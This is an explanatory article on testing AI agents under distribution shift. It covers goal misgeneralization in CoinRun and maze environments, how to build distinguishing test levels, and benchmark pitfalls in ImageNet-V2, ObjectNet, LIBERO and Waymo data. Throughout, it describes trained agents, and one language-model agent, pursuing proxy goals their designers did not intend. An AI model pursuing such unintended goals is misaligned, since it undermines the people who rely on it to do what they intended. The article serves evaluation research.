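Regret is a better guide than low return to which levels expose a flaw, because some levels are impossible to solve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a training method that favours the levels where the current policy earns least. In one of their mazes, about 80% of the levels this method collected had no path to the reward, compared with at most 18% of randomly generated levels. Regret on these levels is zero because no policy could do better. An evaluator who builds a test from the lowest-scoring levels could likewise fill it with levels that no agent can solve.

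### Distinguishing levels

In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse moves through a maze of 13 by 13 cells, about a quarter of which are walls. The episode ends when the mouse reaches a piece of cheese, which earns it 1 point, or after 128 steps. Each step of delay multiplies the value of the point by 0.999. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal.

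Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. In symbols,

Best(proxy, θ) ⊆ Best(intended, θ),

where Best(goal, θ) is the set of policies with the highest expected return for that goal on level θ. Training on such a level can never discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy, and testing on it can never expose an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly.

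A level is *C*-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than *C* short of the best possible return on the intended goal:

Best(proxy, θ) ⊈ Near(intended, θ, *C*),

where Near is the set of policies within *C* of the best. With *C* = 0, every level is one or the other. With a larger *C*, some levels are neither, because pursuing the proxy there costs something but not much.

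| Where the cheese is | Can the mouse reach it? | Kind of level |
|---|---|---|
| In the corner | Yes or no | Non-distinguishing |
| Elsewhere | Yes | Distinguishing |
| Elsewhere | No | Non-distinguishing |

When Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese at random, about 7% of the mazes had no path to it, so moving the cheese did not make those mazes informative.

The definition requires only that *some* policy optimal for the proxy does badly on the intended goal, and a particular agent may follow a different optimal policy. The proxy goal in this maze rewards only the first visit to the corner, so what the mouse does afterwards doesn't affect its proxy return. If it stays in the corner until time runs out, it gets nothing on the intended goal. But suppose it goes on to the cheese, which is 20 steps from the start directly and 60 steps by way of the corner. It then gets 0.999⁵⁹ ≈ 0.94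 instead of 0.999¹⁹ ≈ 0.98, so its regret is only 0.04 even though it went to the wrong place first.

An evaluator can detect this mouse by logging which place it reaches first, or by ending the episode when it reaches either place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took the second approach in another maze, Cheese on a Dish, where the proxy goal is to reach a dish that usually lies under the cheese in training. Touching the dish ends the episode, so an agent that goes to a dish lying elsewhere cannot then get the cheese.

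### How easy levels hide the flaw

Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the shifts they study with three numbers, *C*, α and β. A share α of the training levels is *C*-distinguishing, a larger share β of the levels after the shift is *C*-distinguishing, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. In a shift test, β is the share of distinguishing levels in the test suite.

Their Theorem 1 concerns ordinary training, which aims for the highest average return and stops when it gets close. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training stops within ε of the best possible average. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π for which all of the following hold:

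- *V*(π; training) ≥ best possible − ε, so training could have produced it;
- π is optimal for the proxy goal on the test levels;
- *V*(π; test) < best possible − β*C* on the intended goal.

The proof constructs the policy π to be optimal for the proxy on every level. On non-distinguishing levels, this is also best for the intended goal, so π loses nothing. On each distinguishing level, π picks one of the proxy-optimal behaviours that fall more than *C* short on the intended goal. It can lose at most 1 on each of these levels, and they make up a share α of training, so its average training loss is at most α, which is no more than ε. They make up a share β of the test, so its average test loss exceeds β*C*. The theorem does not show that training will find this policy. That depends on what the learning algorithm picks up most easily.

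β*C* matters when designing a test. If a fifth of the levels are distinguishing (β = 0.2) and *C* is 0.5, the theorem guarantees a loss of little more than 0.1 in the average return. The loss can't exceed 0.2, because the policy is perfect on the other four fifths. A proxy-seeking policy that behaves less harmfully than π, like the mouse that goes on to the cheese, may lose less than 0.1.

An agent can easily lose that much for innocent reasons. In a hypothetical suite of 100 levels, two agents get the same average:

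| | 80 non-distinguishing levels | 20 distinguishing levels | All 100 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound but slow agent | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Fast agent that seeks the proxy | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.88 |

The score on the 20 distinguishing levels separates these agents, but the overall score can't. The evaluator should therefore classify the levels before the test and report the scores for the two groups separately. The other levels are still worth including because they show whether the agent can solve a maze at all.

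In Cheese in the Corner, both β and *C* are high. No shortest path in this grid is longer than 128 steps, so the best return on a solvable level is at least 0.999¹²⁷ ≈ 0.88. A mouse that waits in the corner gets 0. About 93% of the test mazes are solvable, so a mouse that always waits there loses roughly 0.93 × 0.88 ≈ 0.8 on average.

A suite can also consist almost entirely of distinguishing levels and still have a tiny *C*. In Keys and Chests, an agent earns reward only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with twice as many chests as keys and tested it with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless, and occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display. Yet with a discount of 0.999 per step,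 a detour that delays every chest by 30 steps reduces the return by only 3%. The loss becomes large only if the agent runs out of time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also counted the keys the agent was carrying in their version of the environment. Their test levels have ten keys and three chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys is probably collecting them for their own sake.

### How rare the distinguishing levels can be

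Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in all three environments with α between 0.001% and 10%, and with 0% and 100%. They tested each agent on 256 levels from the generator of distinguishing levels. With ordinary training, the agents in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests pursued the proxy until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this.

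The dish result depended on how the agent saw the maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish's position six times in the observation and the cheese's once, to make the dish easier to learn. When they marked the dish only once, even ordinary training was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels. So an evaluator can't assume that the share of distinguishing levels needed in training is the same from one environment to another.

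Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish with α = 0.1%, ordinary training gradually stopped producing proxy-seeking agents after 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, since more training brings the policy closer to the best possible return and so makes ε smaller. When distinguishing levels were rarer, ordinary training still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

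Those methods train the agent mainly on the levels where its estimated regret is highest. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them produced agents that went for the cheese at α = 1%. The most flexible one succeeded in all three environments at every α above zero when it had a solver to compute the best possible return exactly. With a cruder estimate of that return, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. An evaluator could run a similar search against a finished policy to find test levels, but the search would depend just as much on a good estimate of the best possible return.

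A simpler technique from the same experiments is to vary only the feature that distinguishes the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 levels with the same wall layout and starting point, changing only the position of the cheese. A map of the returns showed "blind spots", cheese positions where an otherwise good policy failed. A random sample of mazes might easily miss these, and the average return would hide them.

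### CoinRun and the invisible coin

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization, by Langosco and colleagues, used CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which ends the episode and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, it was at a random place the agent could reach. After training for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, the agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the test levels.

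Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure. In a capability failure, the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level. In goal misgeneralization, it reached the end without getting the coin. They measured capability failures on levels of the type used in training but goal misgeneralization on the test levels, so the capability failure rate doesn't show how often the agent failed in this way when the coin was displaced. Counting three outcomes on the test levels (coin, end without coin, neither) would show this.

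Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Goal misgeneralization became much rarer when just 2% of levels had a randomly placed coin, and it declined further as that share grew. They did not test nonzero shares below 2%.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it when it lies on the way to the end. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would collect an invisible coin, which gives the failure rate of an agent that is completely blind to the coin. The trained agent missed the coin less often than this baseline, even when it had never trained on a randomly placed coin. Their description of the agent as generally ignoring the coin completely is therefore a little too strong. The coin may attract the agent slightly at close range. A visible coin may also have made the agent die or get stuck more often,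 which would also reduce how often it reached the end without the coin. Comparing how often each agent collects the coin would rule out this second explanation.

The test with random coins shows that the agent isn't reliably pursuing the coin, but not what it pursues instead. It might have learned to run right, or to go to the wall that the coin was always next to. Both lead to the same place in every ordinary level, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent seeking the wall should stop there or turn back. The trained agent reached the wall 114 times and each time passed through it and kept moving right, which fits "move right" and not "move to the wall".

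In the same experiment, the trained system's actor and critic were inconsistent with each other. PPO, the learning algorithm, trains the actor to choose actions and the critic to predict future reward. The critic's prediction was highest just to the left of the wall, and whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference to it. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stay at the wall.

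### Correcting a score for accidental success

The invisible coin gives a zero point for the score. Suppose an agent pursues the coin in a share *k* of the levels and otherwise acts as if it weren't there. If a coin-seeking agent collects the coin at rate *h* and a coin-blind agent at rate *b*, the overall rate *r* is *kh* + (1 − *k*)*b*. Solving for *k* gives

*k* = (*r* − *b*) / (*h* − *b*).

For example, an evaluator runs three agents on the same 200 levels, all with displaced coins. A copy of the trained policy with the coin erased from its view collects 60 coins (30%), the trained policy itself collects 90 (45%), and a policy known to seek coins collects 190 (95%). Adjusted for these two baselines, the trained policy's score is (45 − 30)/(95 − 30) = 23%, so the raw 45% overstates how often it goes for the coin.

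The gap between *h* and *b* also shows how informative the levels are. If the coin lay on the usual route in most levels, the blind agent might collect 80% of the coins, leaving a gap of only 15 percentage points. A 3-point error in the raw score would then shift the corrected figure by 20 points, compared with fewer than 5 in the original example.

*k* is only a summary, because a real agent may be weakly drawn to the coin in every level rather than strongly drawn to it in some. The blind agent must be as skilled as the agent under test. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar scale for language models, where 0 is the performance of random actions and 1 is what the model could achieve by fully using its abilities. Random actions would be the wrong zero point for CoinRun, because an agent pressing buttons at random would seldom get far enough to hit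 a coin. The correction would then give a competent runner credit for coins it ran into by accident.

### Levels where the paths divide

Choosing levels carefully can remove most accidental successes before testing. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes with the cheese in or near the top right corner, and found that the agents tended to go to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of these agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). It had been trained with the cheese anywhere in the 5-by-5 region at the corner.

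The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path from the start to the cheese and one to the corner. Mini and colleagues looked for a "decision square", where these two paths separate. If there is none, the agent can follow the route to one goal without giving up the other. They started with 10,000 random mazes and discarded those without a decision square and those with the cheese still in the training region. This left 5,239, so nearly half of the random mazes would have provided little or no evidence about the agent's choice.

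In the mazes that remained, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so it did not simply ignore the cheese and go to the corner. It was less likely to reach the cheese when distances were greater. A simple statistical model used three distances: cheese to corner in a straight line, and decision square to cheese both in steps and in a straight line. It correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even among mazes with equally long paths, as if cheese that looked close attracted the agent more.

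The same policy would do well on a suite with the cheese near the decision square and badly on one with the cheese far away, so an agent may not simply have or lack the target failure. Reporting success by distance would be more useful than reporting a single rate for the whole suite.

### The yellow gem

In some tests neither choice is plainly wrong. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 episodes, excluding those in which it had to pass through the line to get there. This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted lines, but correct behavior if they wanted yellow things. The training reward fits both goals, and the test mazes had no yellow line. A test like this measures the agent's preference, and the agent can't pass or fail until someone states which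 feature it was supposed to follow.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that when the game shrinks each picture from 512 to 64 pixels a side before the agent sees it, the line disappears completely in about half of the levels and the gem in about 20%. If the two disappeared independently, the agent could see both objects in only about 40% of the levels and had no real choice between them in the rest.

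They rebuilt the test with smaller mazes, clearly visible objects and no dead ends, made the episode end when the agent reached either object, and trained more than 1,000 agents. An agent heading for one object still sometimes stepped on the other. To measure how often, they put an invisible object in mazes with a yellow line, and the agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time. They therefore counted reaching an object first in 80% of levels as a full preference for it, and 20% as no preference. On this scale, an agent that reaches the gem first in 65% of levels has a corrected preference of (65 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 75%.

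Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. A few had no preference, although only the random seed differed between training runs. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute much of this to the way screens encode colour. Yellow is a mixture of red and green light, and the agent receives the red, green and blue parts of the picture separately. It can learn to find a yellow line by its red part or its green part, and which one it learns to use is arbitrary. In a related experiment with a plain black background, an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. The apparent preference for colour over shape was therefore partly a result of which channel the agent happened to use.

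A single pair of objects is a weak basis for a claim about what an agent pursues. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested their agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes for each pair. They recorded which object the agent reached first and how often it reached neither. For each agent, they gave every object a score, so that the predicted chance of choosing *A* over *B* depended only on the difference between the two scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. So the choices were mostly consistent, even though training had only rewarded one object at a time.

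In these mazes, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour, the opposite of the yellow gem result. The two experiments used different objects, colours and mazes, so neither result is a general rule about what agents learn. Brown and Young also trained some agents on one object and then on another. After the second stage, these agents were still drawn to features of the first object, so an evaluator who looks for proxies only in the latest training stage may miss some.

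### Separating a wrong goal from a lost ability

A low score on a distinguishing level can mean either that the agent pursued the proxy or that it could not cope with the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two checks to tell these apart. They confirmed that the agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels, and they rescored the runs on distinguishing levels by the proxy goal, giving a point for reaching the corner or the dish. The proxy return rose as the return for reaching the cheese fell, whereas an agent that had got lost would have scored poorly on both.

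This only works if the evaluator has guessed the proxy. Langosco and colleagues wanted a definition that also covers unknown goals, and used a test from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. The test compares two descriptions of a moving object. As a device, it follows a fixed table that gives its next move from its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, apart from occasional random moves. As an agent, it has a goal somewhere on the grid and usually takes the best step towards it. One computes how likely the observed path is under each description, averaged over all possible tables and over all possible goals. If the two descriptions start out equally probable, then

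*P*(agent | path) = *p*(path | agent) / [*p*(path | agent) + *p*(path | device)].

By this definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward on the test is low and the paths are, on average, more likely under the agent description. Langosco and colleagues tested this definition on scripted behaviour in a 20-by-20 grid. Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a more likely path.

| Behaviour | −log *p*(path given agent) | −log *p*(path given device) | Probability of being an agent |
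|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goes straight to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random until it crosses a remembered route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |

The test separated these cases correctly, but they were easy because a random walk looks nothing like purposeful movement. The test counted every accessible square as a possible goal, so a script that replays a straight route across open ground would also look like an agent heading for the end of that route. Langosco and colleagues concede that in large environments, sensible starting probabilities for the goals are hard to choose and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

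The verdict also depends on which devices and goals the observer allows, which is why Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative. Their borderline example is a thermostat, which one can describe about equally simply as reacting to the temperature or as trying to keep it steady. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that no such measure is objective, because it only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. This is less of a problem for a shift test, because the evaluator usually needs to know only whether a policy goes to the corner or to the cheese, and can fix the list of candidate goals before the test.

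Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B in text versions of small mazes. The model succeeded in every run when it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. The success rate would hardly have revealed these detours. The model's perfect record with the door shows that it could use keys and find its way, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

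In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The proper baseline for this figure is how often the model takes the same path when the key isn't there, not 50%, because it might take that path more often anyway. This baseline serves the same purpose as the invisible coin.

Behaviour alone may not show whether an agent that passes by the cheese has failed to detect it. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels, or groups of internal values, in their maze policy that seemed to track the position of the cheese. They replaced these values with ones from another maze. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The policy therefore used information about where the cheese was,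 so a failure to detect the cheese probably doesn't explain most of its trips to the corner.

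## Separating the intended shift from other changes

When an evaluator moves the cheese in a maze, the mouse's route also gets longer or shorter. Most shifts bring unplanned changes like this, and some of these changes lower the score of an agent that doesn't have the target failure. The new cases may be harder for every agent, or have no solution. The answer key may contain mistakes. The evaluator may have selected the new cases differently from the old ones, or written unclear instructions. In image classification, researchers re-examined two well-known benchmarks and found that problems like these accounted for a substantial part of the drop in accuracy.

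### ImageNet-V2 and lucky images

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs long used to train and compare image classifiers. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a second test set for it, ImageNet-V2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They wanted to know whether researchers, after years of competing on the old test images, had fitted their classifiers too closely to them. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images.

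*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of this drop to how Recht and colleagues chose their images. For both ImageNet and the new test set, crowd workers picked out the candidate photographs that showed, say, a goldfish. The share of workers who pick an image is its selection frequency. Classifiers are more accurate on images with a high selection frequency, so Recht and colleagues matched the two test sets on it. If 40% of ImageNet's goldfish had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, they would take four of their ten new goldfish from candidates in that range.

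However, each image was judged by only about ten workers, so its measured frequency was partly luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching coins from two piles, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If someone flips each fair coin ten times and keeps only those that land heads every time, about one in a thousand, the kept coins will have the same record as the coins in the first pile. In later flips, though, they will land heads only half the time. The candidate images were less clear on average than ImageNet's, which had already been through a selection. A candidate's high measured frequency was therefore more likely to be due to luck than the same frequency for an ImageNet image.

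Engstrom and colleagues work this out in a simple model. Suppose the true selection frequencies follow a Beta(*α* + 1, *β*) distribution in ImageNet and a Beta(*α*, *β*) distribution among the candidates, and *n* workers judge each image. The matched set is then a mixture:

*n*/(*n* + *α* + *β*) × ImageNet's distribution + (*α* + *β*)/(*n* + *α* + *β*) × the candidates' distribution.

With *α* = *β* = 2, 29% of the new set follows the candidates' distribution when there are ten workers, and 9% does when there are 40. The share stays above zero for any finite number of workers.

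To check the explanation, Engstrom and colleagues collected new judgments of each image from 40 workers. The average selection frequencies were 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, compared with the 71% and 73% that Recht and colleagues had measured. Both averages rose, probably because of stricter quality control, but ImageNet's was now higher. Engstrom and colleagues also repeated the matching on the original judgments, using five workers per image instead of ten. The accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if the explanation is correct.

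They then estimated how accurate classifiers would be if ImageNet-V2 had the same true selection frequencies as ImageNet.

| Method | Drop in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 ± 1.0 |
| Reweighting by the new measurements | 5.7 |
| The same, with a standard correction for the remaining noise | 4.6 |
| A statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

By the last estimate, selection explains 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The other 3.6 could come from harmless differences between the collections or from overfitting to the old test set, and this analysis can't separate the two.

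If an evaluator matches levels by difficulty but runs the agent only once on each candidate level, some hard levels will look easy because the agent got lucky. The evaluator should use one set of runs to choose the levels and a fresh set to measure how hard the chosen levels are.

### ObjectNet and the question of which object

For ObjectNet, which Andrei Barbu and colleagues released in 2019, crowd workers photographed household objects at home, deliberately varying the background, viewpoint and rotation. Image classifiers' performance fell by 40–45% compared with other benchmarks.

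Ali Borji (2020) pointed out that many ObjectNet photographs contain several objects, while the answer key accepts only one. A classifier that names the table under a teapot may therefore be marked wrong even though it can recognize teapots. When Borji ran classifiers on the intended object alone instead of the whole scene, performance rose by around 20–30% in his own code. Compared with the published ObjectNet results, the gain was smaller, recovering around 10–15% of the performance loss. He still concluded that classifiers do very badly on ObjectNet.

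Isolating the object removes the other objects a model might name instead, but it also removes most of the background, which was part of the intended shift. The resulting gain in accuracy may therefore overstate how much of the original drop came from uncertainty about which object to name.

### New objects and changed appearance

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar an input looks, so a system can set unfamiliar inputs aside. Developers often test detectors on pictures of objects the classifier wasn't trained on. If these pictures come from a different source, their style or framing changes along with the object, and a detector can do well on the test by responding to either the unfamiliar object or the different style or framing.

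*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) presents a test set in which the objects are new but the appearance changes little. It has 31,807 images of 637 kinds of object, all from the larger collection that also supplied ImageNet's training pictures. Yang and colleagues also found labelling mistakes in earlier test sets. One set counted "pastry dough" as new although the training classes include "dough". Another counted "basin" as new although many of its pictures are indistinguishable from the training class "lakeside". A detector that treated these pictures as familiar would have been right, but the test would have marked it wrong. To avoid such mistakes, they spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand and another six reviewing the images.

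One study compared ImageNet-OOD, which shows new objects, with ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects in unfamiliar styles, such as paintings. It divided each set into 100 groups by the images' distance from the nearest training image, as measured by a separate neural network. At similar distances, the newer detectors reacted more strongly to familiar objects in new styles than to new objects. Zooming a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's prediction unchanged, but two detectors' rankings of the picture fell by nearly 40%.

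On ImageNet-OOD, the newer detectors were hardly any better at finding new objects than the simplest method, which uses only the classifier's confidence in its top answer. Unlike the comparison at equal distance, this result doesn't depend on the network used to measure distance.

### A two-by-two design

With a simulator, an evaluator can make two changes separately and then together. Suppose an agent at a junction has to turn towards a visible exit, and the colour of a sign predicted the exit's side in 90% of training levels. The agent could use the sign's colour as a shortcut, and the distribution shift is new scenery.

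1. Generate one set of mazes, say 200.
2. Make four versions of each maze, with familiar or new scenery and with a sign that agrees with the exit or contradicts it.
3. Run the same frozen policy on all four versions.
4. Compare the success rates one change at a time.

In this hypothetical example, two agents have the same score with neither change and with both:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
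| Familiar scenery, helpful sign | 96% | 96% |
| Familiar scenery, misleading sign | 90% | 95% |
| New scenery, helpful sign | 80% | 42% |
| New scenery, misleading sign | 40% | 40% |

An evaluator who ran only the first and last versions would see both agents' scores fall by 56 points. Changing the scenery alone lowers agent B's score by 54 points, and the sign makes almost no difference, so this agent mainly has trouble with unfamiliar scenery. A misleading sign lowers agent A's score by 6 points in familiar scenery and 40 in new scenery. The 34-point difference is the interaction between the two changes. Agent A seems to rely on the exit when it can recognize it and on the sign when it can't.

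Every maze appears in all four versions, so differences in difficulty between mazes cancel out. But the comparison works badly when success rates are near 0% or 100%. If agent B had succeeded only 3% of the time in new scenery with a helpful sign, a misleading sign could have lowered its success rate by at most 3 points, even if it always followed the sign.

### Scoring against the best achievable result

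The two-by-two design can still give misleading results if the new scenery hides the exit, because even a sound agent would then have to guess. Regret corrects for this by comparing each agent with the best possible policy on the same level. Suppose an agent solves 90% of the familiar levels, all of which are solvable, and 72% of the shifted levels, only 80% of which are solvable. It has solved 90% of the solvable levels in both sets, so the 18-point drop is entirely due to the impossible levels.

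The best possible policy has to work from the same observations as the agent. A planner with access to the simulator's memory can cross a maze in total darkness, but this doesn't mean an agent with a camera should be able to. For tests with written instructions, the evaluator can show people the instruction and the agent's camera view and ask them which object the agent should pick up. If people disagree with each other, the case should be left out or scored separately.

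In large environments, the evaluator often can't compute the best possible score. They can instead use the highest score achieved by any policy, or by a person who controls the agent through the same camera, as a lower bound. This can show that a set of levels is mostly solvable, but low scores from every known policy don't show that the levels are impossible.

### Re-splitting one collection

Collecting new data for a test risks changing the format, the sensors or the selection procedure. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, avoid this by dividing an existing collection differently. They study programs that predict where road users will go next, using about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The procedure has four steps:

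1. Choose a function that describes each scene, for example by counting the road users that don't affect the self-driving vehicle.
2. Hold out an extreme group, such as the 15% of scenes with the highest counts.
3. Train on part of the remaining scenes, then compare the error on the rest of them with the error on the held-out group.
4. Divide the same collection at random, train again, and measure the gap that appears without any intended shift.

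In one of the three benchmarks, the test also deletes the irrelevant road users from the held-out scenes, which should leave the predictions for the vehicle unchanged. The table shows how much the error rose from the familiar scenes to the held-out ones. The error is the distance from the vehicle's true final position to the closest of six predicted positions.

| Model | Random split | Crowded scenes held out |
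|---|---|---|
| Naive baseline | +1.2% | +12.3% |
| AutoBot | −0.7% | +27.4% |
| SceneTransformer | +1.3% | +23.2% |
| Wayformer | +0.9% | +21.3% |
| MTR | +0.2% | +21.3% |

Navarro and colleagues attribute all such differences to the shift they induced. But the naive baseline's error also rose by 12.3%, even though it uses neither the map nor other road users as input and so can't be affected by deleting some of them. The held-out scenes are probably harder in some other way, for instance because the vehicle itself moves less predictably in them.

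If this extra difficulty raised every model's error by the same proportion, the rest of the increase would be about 13% for AutoBot (1.274/1.123 = 1.13) and 8% for Wayformer and MTR. This correction is rough because the naive model's error is over 11 metres, while the others' errors are between 2 and 6 metres. Re-splitting keeps the format fixed, but the difficulty can still change, so it works best with a baseline that can't respond to the intended change.

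### Fine-tuning on a few shifted examples

Another way to investigate a drop is to see whether a little more training removes it. Nelson Liu and colleagues (2019) called this "inoculation by fine-tuning" and used it on difficult test sets for language models. They trained each model further on a few examples from the difficult set, then measured how well it had adapted. Some sets stopped being difficult, while others remained hard.

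For a policy, the evaluator would set aside some shifted levels for fine-tuning and keep the rest for testing. It helps to fine-tune several copies of the policy on increasing numbers of shifted levels, perhaps 10, 50 and 200. Another copy should get the same amount of extra training on ordinary levels, because extra training alone might raise the score. The evaluator then tests every copy on both the held-out shifted levels and ordinary levels.

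| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The gap closes and the original score holds | The first training lacked such cases, and the model can learn them quickly | Whether the model learned the general skill or a quirk of these levels |
| The shifted score stays low | These examples weren't enough for this model | Whether the model is too limited, the examples are too few, or the levels are impossible or wrongly scored |
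| The original score falls | What the model learned from the new levels interferes with the old ones | Whether the two sets demand conflicting behaviour or the model simply forgot |

If fine-tuning closes the performance gap, that doesn't show the original policy was free of the failure. A CoinRun agent that has only learned to run right might start going for the coin after a little practice with displaced coins, but it still had the wrong goal before that practice. Fine-tuning does help explain where a failure came from and how hard it is to repair.

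### Robot arms and the LIBERO variants

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. LIBERO, a popular benchmark for these models, has 40 simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a stove. Its test tasks differ from the training tasks only slightly, in where the objects start. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 92.4% and 100% on LIBERO's four suites for a small model that can't process text and instead looks up each task by number.

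Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, altered the tasks to see whether high scores came from memorised movements. One of the models they tested was π0.5, which has a success rate of 97% on the original tasks according to Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, averaged its LIBERO-PRO results over the four suites:

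| Change | Success rate of π0.5 |
|---|---|
| Objects restyled | about 96% |
| Instruction reworded | about 96% |
| Object positions swapped | 20.8% |
| Different task in the same scene | 0.75% |

These results resemble a two-by-two design with one version missing, a different task with a reworded instruction. Zhou and colleagues don't combine new tasks with other changes, to avoid creating impossible tasks. A memorised movement still works when the instruction is reworded but fails when the task is different, so the 96% on reworded instructions is weak evidence that π0.5 understands them. In separate checks, Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with random letters and removed the target object, and the arm moved almost as before. The task can't succeed without the object, so only the movement is informative in the object-removal check.

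Impossible tasks can't explain the 0.75%. Tang and colleagues trained another model on LIBERO by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. It succeeded in 74.4% of episodes on the original tasks and 57.4% on the new ones, so most of the new tasks can be solved.

Failures are harder to interpret under some of *LIBERO-PRO*'s changes than others. Swapping two objects changes both what the model sees and how the arm has to move, although *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) treats each of the benchmark's changes as isolating a different source of shift. A failure after a swap could mean that the model didn't locate the object or that it couldn't carry out the new movement. Zhou and colleagues saw the arm reach for an object's usual place after they had moved the object, which points to the first explanation.

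Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, made seven kinds of change. These are the success rates of four of their models, in percent:

| | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera position | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Instruction wording | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
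| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

Changes to the camera, lighting, background or image noise don't alter the physical task, so they come closest to testing perception alone. Even then, a good score may not have the obvious explanation. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera but left the one on the robot's wrist working, three models still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time. Their tolerance of new lighting may therefore depend largely on the wrist camera.

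The layout category combines two changes, added objects and moved targets. For π0 and UniVLA, adding objects reduced performance slightly, and moving the target reduced it much more.

Rewording an instruction can also change its meaning. One rewrite turns "push the plate to the front of the stove" into an order to propel a "flat surface used for holding food" towards "the area designated for cooking heat adjustment", which a person might reasonably take to be the stove's knobs. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of the four suites. When they named a different target object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. OpenVLA-OFT, like π0.5, handled rewording well because it made little use of the instruction.

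Even the camera tests in *LIBERO-Plus* may change the instruction as well as the camera. The software stores details of each change in the names of its task files, and *MiniWAM* (2026) notes that these details also appear at the end of the raw instructions. A model given the raw instructions therefore gets different text whenever the camera moves. *MiniWAM* uses the original instructions instead, except in the tests of wording.

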